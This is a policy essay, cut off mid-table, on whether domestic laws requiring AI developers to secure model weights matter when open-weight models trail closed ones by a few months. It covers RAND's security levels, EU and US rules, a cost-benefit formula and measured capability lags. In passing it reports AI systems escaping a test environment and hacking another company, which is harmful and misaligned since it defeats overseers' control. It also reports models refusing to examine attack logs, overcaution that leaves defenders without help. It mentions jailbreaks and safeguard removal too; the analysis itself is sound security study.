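# Whether domestic weight-security mandates matter when rival developers release open weights

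## Model weights, the laws that protect them, and open-weight releases

A weight-security mandate is a law that requires AI developers to protect their models' parameters, known as weights, against theft. The European Union, California and New York have all adopted such rules since 2024. The rules matter most for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the weights of their best models private. Other companies, the leading ones mostly Chinese, publish their weights for anyone to download, and their models trail the closed ones by months rather than years. People disagree about how much one country's law can achieve under these conditions.

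### What weights are and what a thief gains

A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, though the term usually also covers the numbers it adds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines weights similarly, as parameters that scale the signals passing between neurons. A computer sets these numbers during training. It feeds the network enormous amounts of text, compares the network's predictions with what actually comes next, and adjusts the weights a little each time.

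Training a large AI model is expensive, but running it is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), so a text as long as a novel would have cost under a dollar in 2024. Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training. According to RAND, the thief then needs only chips to run the model and its architecture, meaning the layout of the network into which the weights fit. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

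A developer also cannot supervise or recall a copy of the weights that someone else holds. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to its servers. The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them and shut down accounts. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without these controls, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and pass on further copies.

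Stealing a model's weights does not teach the thief how to build the next model. That know-how is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some of it can pass in a brief conversation. Weights are a single digital artifact, and a leading model's weights run to terabytes. This makes them more practical to guard than know-how, and probably more practical to regulate.

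An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Once someone has the file on their own machine, a stolen closed model works the same way as a downloaded open one. The two cases differ in who has the model and when. An open release reaches everybody at once, on a date the developer picks and after whatever tests the developer chose to run. A thief may take a model months before its release, or take one the developer never meant to release, and a government that steals a model has good reason to keep quiet and share it with nobody. RAND observes that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. The developer therefore has to weigh the model's risks when deciding whether to publish it.

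### RAND's five security levels

How hard weights are to steal depends on who is trying. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software or plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device to bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

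| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights only on servers, with managed encryption keys; outside security reviews |
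| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
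| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state cares about most | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at SL4 makes large files slow to steal. If the storage system can send out at most one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice.

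RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed widely about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also argues that AI companies face state threats that no company can handle alone. The experts consulted for the paper ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security services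 to AI companies. If the paper is right, a law that applies only to companies can provide only part of the protection needed.

The leading developers appear to be near the middle of the scale. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The ratings come from two unnamed people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), which would ordinarily call for some caution. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated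 insiders and against government hackers using advanced techniques. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

### What the laws require

RAND's scale describes the security needed to stop a given attacker, but not which attacker a company should be able to stop. A legislator who wants a minimum standard has to decide that, and so far legislators have mostly avoided doing so.

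The EU comes closest. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that carry "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and those that don't must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies signed early, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

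In Commitment 6 of the Code, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and the physical infrastructure around them. Protection is adequate if the remaining systemic risk from unauthorised release, unauthorised access or theft is acceptable. The duty applies throughout the model's life, including before release, and ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

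Commitment 6 requires a level of protection but leaves it flexible, since it does not specify a security level from RAND's scale or any other. The Code puts more emphasis on explanation. Each developer must send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, describing its "Security Goal", the measures it has taken and how these meet the goal, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's study. A developer that departs from the Code's own list of measures must justify the substitute. If weights leak in a serious breach, the developer must tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, according to the reporting rules on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

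California took a lighter approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a far more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year later. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computational operations, and its main duties fall on those whose revenue also exceeds a threshold. These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They must review it at least once a year, and a violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of state and federal proposals. SB 53 is a disclosure law. The state can hold a company to its published framework, but the company decides what to put in it and can meet the disclosure requirement by describing an SL2 programme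 rather than an SL4 one.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, treats weight security in nearly the same way as California's law. As amended, it requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the cybersecurity of their weights, but it sets no level of protection. An early version would have made outside evaluations compulsory, but industry fought the provision, and CSIS records that the signed text omitted it. The act's procedural rules are stricter than California's: developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Illinois legislators have since approved a similar bill, SB 315, which adds compulsory independent audits. Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

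The state laws are weak on theft because they seem not to require a developer to report stolen weights until someone uses them to cause harm. Their definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the EU Code, a developer must report the loss of the weights itself as a breach.

### The record of theft

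There appears to be no public report so far of an outside attacker stealing a leading closed model's weights. But the tools for attempting such a theft are spreading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI in their cyber operations.

RAND knows of at least one leak, and perhaps two, in which a developer permanently lost control of a leading model. The first involved a language model from Meta in 2023, and the possible second involved one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak involved a break-in, so they are weak evidence of how well a developer's own servers would withstand an attack, but they do show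 how quickly a developer can lose control of a model once outsiders have a copy.

The incidents of 2026 came closer to weight theft but did not amount to it. In September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached the company's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (see also Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI systems had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Associated Press, 2026). Also in September, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according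 to International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026). "Stealing" in that headline refers to extracting the models' capabilities, which a rival can do without access to the weights by training its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation.

The clean public record is limited evidence that no weights have been stolen, because several thefts could have gone undetected or unreported. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. A developer that found a theft would have commercial reasons to say little about it, and reports under the EU Code go to a regulator, not the public.

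### The models anyone can download

Open-weight developers let anyone download the kind of weights that these laws require others to guard. The main ones are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). People in the West also use their models for serious work. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many of the world's open-weight models, turned to GLM 5.2 to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's systems after Anthropic's models refused to examine the logs. What does a country gain by guarding its developers' weights if anyone can soon download a model nearly as good?

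## How much harm a mandate prevents when an open model is close behind

A weight-security mandate prevents harm only if a thief could do more with the stolen model than with one that anyone can download. Suppose a criminal group steals a closed model that finds software flaws better than any open one does. The theft makes the group more dangerous until someone publishes an open model that is just as good, and from then on the stolen copy adds almost nothing. The law's marginal benefit is therefore the difference between the harm that would occur without it and the harm that would occur with it, given that open models are available in both cases.

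*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for making this kind of comparison for open releases. It defines a model's marginal risk as the risk the model adds to what society already faces from closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst using the method names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the open model makes things worse, considers how easily new defences could cope, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse and found that six had left this analysis incomplete. In February 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a good deal in faked sexual images of real people. Models have since become far better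 at hacking, so the judgement about software flaws is out of date, but the method still works. To apply it to theft, an analyst would count open models as part of the existing risk and estimate how much risk the stolen closed model adds.

Bengio and colleagues point out that successive open releases may each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal. If open models are nearly as dangerous as closed ones, a mandate prevents little harm, which is a reason to worry about the open models as much as to doubt the mandate.

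### The calculation

If a thief steals a closed model's weights *a* months after the model's public release, and an open model catches up *T* months after that release, the thief is ahead for *T − a* months. If the thief does *h* more harm per month during that lead than the best open model would have allowed, the extra harm totals *h × (T − a)*.

Some harm lasts longer than the lead. A thief might use a superior model to break into a government network and stay there for years, whatever anyone publishes later. Call this lasting part *K*. A mandate does not rule theft out, but it lowers the chance from *p0* to *p1*. Its expected benefit *B* is the reduction in that chance multiplied by the harm a theft would do:

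B = (p0 − p1) × [h × (T − a) + K]

This holds while *T* is greater than *a*. If an open model has already caught up, the thief gains almost nothing and *B* is roughly zero. If the theft happens before the release, *a* is negative and the thief's lead is longer.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. Say a mandate cuts the risk of theft from 20% to 5%, the extra harm is $2 billion a month, the thief strikes one month after release, and nothing outlasts the catch-up. With a lag of 4 months, the benefit is 0.15 × $2 billion × 3, or $0.9 billion. With a lag of 12 months it is 0.15 × $2 billion × 11, or $3.3 billion. Each extra month of lag adds $300 million. The picture changes once *K* is large:

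| Lasting harm (K) | Benefit if T = 4 months | Benefit if T = 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.9 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $10 billion | $2.4 billion | $4.8 billion |
| $50 billion | $8.4 billion | $10.8 billion |

When *K* is zero, the mandate is almost four times as valuable if open models are twelve months behind as it is if they are four months behind. When *K* is $50 billion, it is less than a third more valuable. The size of the gap therefore matters a lot for some kinds of harm and much less for others.

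The formula treats *h* as constant, but the thief's advantage shrinks as better open models appear, so *h* is best read as an average. The formula also counts only the benefit of security that companies would not have paid for without the law. If a disclosure law such as California's or New York's does not change what developers do, *p0* and *p1* are the same and the benefit is zero regardless of the lag.

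It also covers only one theft. A short lag limits what a thief gains from one copy, but a spy with lasting access to a developer's network could keep gaining by copying every new model. If the developer released a model every three months, open models took four months to match each one, and the spy copied each model a month after release, each new copy would arrive just as the previous one lost its value, so the spy would always be ahead of open models. With the numbers above, a year of this would do $24 billion of extra harm, compared with $6 billion for a single theft.

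### What each kind of attacker would use instead

The harm from a theft depends heavily on who commits it, because attackers differ in what they could use if they stole nothing.

| Attacker | What it would use without a theft | What belongs in K |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Commercial models with their safeguards bypassed; open models | Undiscovered software flaws, stolen data, hidden access to networks |
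| Terrorist groups | Open models with their safeguards removed | Weapon designs and know-how |
| Rival developers | Their own models, improved by distillation | Faster progress on their next models |
| States | Their own country's models, perhaps including secret ones | Intelligence, long-term access to networks, military advantage |

Criminals have plenty of substitutes for stolen weights. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the underground market had settled on selling jailbreaks, which get a commercial model to answer requests it should refuse. The security company Rapid7 found that most criminal AI services in early 2026 depended on jailbreaks, repackaged commercial services or altered open models, and did not appear to use models built by criminals. In July 2026 the security firm ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face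 labeled as having no guardrails.

These substitutes are good enough for a lot of crime. The legal and security publication Lawfare describes a hacker who used two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on the user's own machine. According to Lawfare, open models speed up expert hackers but cannot yet run a whole campaign by themselves. So *h* is probably close to zero for ordinary hacking, and a stolen model would matter mainly for attacks still too difficult for open ones.

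After an open model catches up, the advantage criminals could keep from a stolen model is mostly a stock of software flaws. In May 2026 Google reported what it believes is the first zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI, according to ThreatDown. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. A gang with a stolen model might find many such flaws and save them for later. But once an equally good open model is available, defenders can find and fix the same flaws, so the stock would lose value over time.

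It would be worse if the gang sold the weights or posted them online, as somebody did with Meta's model in 2023. Every other attacker could then use the weights too, and *h* would have to include the harm that all the attackers do.

Terrorist groups are unlikely to break into a leading AI company. They would more likely get a leaked model or download an open one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have already retrained thousands of open text models to remove their safeguards.

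The main fear is biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. *K* should not include the full harm of a biological attack if an open model would offer the same help a few months later. Including it would make almost any mandate seem worthwhile, even though the group could still carry out the attack once the open model was released. The delay saves lives only if something changes in the meantime, for example if the police catch the group or defences improve.

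The open model might also never be as useful to an attacker. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which developers removed dangerous biology from the training data and greatly reduced the model's knowledge of it, although a similar attempt with one of OpenAI's open models did not work. An open model could therefore match a closed one at programming and still be much less useful for making a weapon. *T* should measure the lag in the capability the attacker needs, which general rankings of models may predict poorly.

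Rival developers can distill a model instead of stealing its weights. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones but not level with them. If so, stealing a released model would save a rival only those few months, which suggests a modest *h*.

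*K* could be much larger. A rival with the weights could query the model without limit or detection, continue training it, and use it to help build a successor. If the rival released the successor with open weights, every attacker would get a better model sooner. The formula treats *T* as fixed, so *K* has to include this effect too.

**States** have the most to gain from theft and are the hardest to stop. Without stolen weights, a state would use models from its own companies, which need not be public. Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its armed forces and security services. For a state with such a model, *T* is the time its own best model takes to catch up with the stolen one, and this could be shorter than the public lag. *K* may still be enormous, since an intelligence service can use a few months' lead to get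 into networks that it will exploit for years.

A mandate helps against states only if it lowers their chances of success, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether any measures could do that against a leading state's top-priority operation. In the last row of the earlier example, *K* is $50 billion and the lag is 4 months. If the law cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, the benefit is $8.4 billion. If its standard is enough to stop criminals but barely slows a state, and the risk falls only to 18%, the benefit is $1.1 billion. Against states, the strictness of the law matters more than how far behind the open models are.

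### What defenders can do with a few months

A delay is worth more if people use it to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why there is a delay. In the paper's model, an AI's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing power, and the same sum buys better performance over time as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford what only the biggest spenders could afford before, while the biggest spenders move on to something better. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first at a few large companies and spread from there. Pilz and colleagues call the time before malicious actors get hold of them the "critical period".

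In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the same interval an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments cannot keep a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, out of everyone's hands forever, because it gets cheaper every year. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

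She does favour modest delays, and would use the time to strengthen the defences of power companies and other essential services, build the newest models into security software, plan for recovery from major attacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise urges governments to reduce the damage that widely available AI can do, as well as trying to influence who has it.

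The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, applies this idea to hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have similar models without safeguards. It put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026. Theft of a closed model's weights takes this time away, and if the thief keeps quiet, defenders will go on planning as if they still had it.

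Anthropic ran something close to a test of whether four to seven months is long enough to do anything useful. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June.

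Repairs were much slower in the open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 of these, and by 22 May it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic pointed out that the programme was still early in the 90 days that finders usually allow for repairs. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "weird" that so few flaws had patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

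The 90 days have since passed, and the number of recorded fixes is still low. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted fixes for 202 of the 26,153 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, less than 1%. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but his figures come from Anthropic. The count is low partly because people have to check each finding before Anthropic sends it to a maintainer, and only about a tenth had reached one. Some of the rest will turn out to be false alarms. But the ledger shows fixes for only about 8% of the findings that did reach maintainers.

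A few months are therefore too short for much of the volunteer-run software that the internet depends on, but long enough for organisations that can repair their own code, such as Mozilla. Companies using a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own software, according to Anthropic. Even these organisations need some of the time for distribution, because a patch protects users only once they install it.

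However, slow repairs make an early theft worse. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in May could have searched for the same flaws while nearly all of them were still unrepaired. Schneier would probably disagree, since he denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, *h* is small. AISI's tests are evidence against him. AISI counts Mythos Preview's results among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023, though its tests cover whole attacks as well as the search for flaws.

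A four-month delay has some value in biology, but much less than in software. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with the US programme to develop Covid vaccines. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that a very good model for predicting proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Four months will not produce a new vaccine, but it might be enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders or buy more protective equipment. Toner concedes that some buffers may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to avoid great damage.

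### When the thief can go to another developer

A thief who cannot rob one developer may find an equally good model at a company that the law does not cover, a possibility the calculation has so far left out. Economists have studied this kind of problem since Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) distinguished several ways in which separate efforts can combine into a shared benefit. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contribution provides, while under the best-shot rule only the largest contribution counts. A city wall follows the weakest-link rule, because attackers will climb it at its lowest point.

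The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer security. Two parties choose how much effort to make, *x1* and *x2*. In the weakest-link case, the probability *P* that the system holds depends on the smaller of the two. If party 1 values a working system at *v1* and pays *c1* for each unit of effort, its expected payoff is

P(min(x1, x2)) × v1 − c1 × x1

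Neither party has a reason to make more effort than the other, because the extra effort costs money without raising the minimum. The party with the lower benefit relative to its costs therefore determines the level of security for both. Varian also shows that when parties' costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties join, because each new party might be the weakest so far.

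For weight theft, *p0* and *p1* should therefore be the chances that the attacker gets a model of this quality from *anyone*. In the first example, a mandate cut the risk from 20% to 5% and was worth $0.9 billion at a four-month lag. Suppose the thief would have a 15% chance of success against an equally capable developer abroad. By choosing the easier target, the thief keeps that 15% chance after the law takes effect, so the benefit falls to $0.3 billion. If the foreign developer is as easy to rob as the domestic one was before the mandate, the benefit is zero. It is also zero if a developer publishes an equally good model, because attackers can get that model without stealing it.

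For the weakest-link case, Varian proposes that a court set a common standard of due care and charge the cost of a failure to any party that fell short. He shows that simply making each party pay for the damage does not generally work. If the court chooses the right standard, each party does best by meeting it, provided that the other does too. A weight-security mandate could set such a standard, but only for developers under the legislature's jurisdiction.

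A country that acts alone may still lead others to follow. In Varian's model, if one party moves first and the other sees its choice, both end up at the highest level of security that the less committed party would choose for itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory on people in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. As the theory predicts, participants left the work to others least often under the weakest-link rule and most often under the best-shot rule. This is mildly encouraging for international standards, but only if other countries want some security themselves. A government that expects its own spies to benefit from lax security has little reason to match a stricter law abroad.

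The weakest-link problem is less severe while only a few companies lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so one federal law could cover them. The same law would achieve much less in a country that had only one of several equally good developers. An American law would also lose some of its effect if foreign companies built equally good closed models and protected them badly.

Varian's paper also models a simple contest between a defender and an attacker, in which each side compares the cost of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's cost is lower relative to its gain, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to spend as much as it can and the attacker keeps trying. An open model that is close behind reduces what a thief gains from success, so some thieves will not try. This lowers *p0*, and the benefit of a mandate shrinks faster than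 the earlier table suggests. The effect applies mostly to criminals, who can download a substitute. A state that wants lasting access to foreign networks will keep trying even if the best open model is only a few months behind.

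## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most measurements published in 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. That range is wide enough to change the case for a mandate. In the earlier example with no lasting harm, the mandate is worth $0.6 billion if the lag is three months and $2.1 billion if it is eight. The range is partly due to real differences in the lag from skill to skill, and partly to how researchers choose tests and calculate the lag.

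### Computing a lag

An open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first public closed model that scored at least as high on the same test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates this using a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that closed models had first reached 64 days earlier with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

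By 3 December Raschka's figure had risen to 93 days. Nobody had released a better open model in the meantime, so the best one available still matched the same closed model, which was now 29 days older. The lag falls when a strong open model comes out, then grows by one day each day until the next one. Figures from release day therefore understate how far open models usually trail closed ones.

Neither number measures how long open developers will need to match the best closed model. On 3 December that was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, and nobody knows when an open model will reach that score. That wait is the *T* that matters for a theft, because a thief would rather steal December's model than September's. Past lags predict it well only if open developers keep up their pace. They also leave out the hardest cases, because researchers can't compute a lag until an open model catches up.

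Raschka's rule also shortens lags a little because closed models improve in jumps. An open model that falls between two closed models is treated as matching the better, more recent one, even though it may still be somewhat worse.

By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the day its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is the best American open model on the index and trails the best Chinese one by about three months.

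### General ability

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that open models had trailed closed ones on this index by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual cases varied far more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a time in 2024.

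In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the figure is only slightly higher than Epoch's October estimate and Epoch had changed its method. In October it plotted the best open and best closed scores over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. In May it took the best open model on each day of the period and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better.

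The size of the lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew from four months to six. The choice matters because the scores are noisy. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 152, but Epoch's range for it was 148 to 159, which includes the 158 scored by GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI three days later.

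Epoch thinks its estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses private tests as well as public ones, and finds longer lags. It borrows a method from educational testing, treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability *θi* and each task *j* a difficulty *δj*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

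p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − δj))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best explain which models solved which tasks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then compares the open model's ability with those of earlier American models. The advantage over a simple average is that hard tasks separate strong models even when they all do well on the easy ones.

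By this method CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, but the leading Chinese models in these comparisons have open weights.

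### Hacking

AISI's estimate of four to seven months, published in July 2026, combines results from two kinds of test. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest require an expert with at least ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts at every task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

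The upper end comes from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

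Other researchers have found similar figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the October 2026 result from Epoch's hacking index, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a study that grades tasks by how long they take human professionals found that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

In July AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Kimi K3 came out the same month, and at first its test results suggested that open models would struggle to do so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it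 can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) in the *South China Morning Post*.

The best American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, but Kimi K3 never did. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven. The two institutes called these results preliminary because they had run only a few tests, and they did not convert them into a lag in months.

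Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better, even though the company said in October that it had reduced the model's ability to hack, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI treats Anthropic's Mythos 5, which dates from June, as representative of the best closed models of that month. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months.

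AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. Adding July's lag of four to seven months to June would have predicted that an open model would match Mythos 5 between October and January, and one did. One correct forecast is limited evidence, but this one held up after an unusually large jump by the closed models.

### Why the figures differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how far the answer depends on the test. Five comparisons of the same model give lags from two months to eight:

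| Comparison | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported, as CAISI reads them | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement in its technical paper | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
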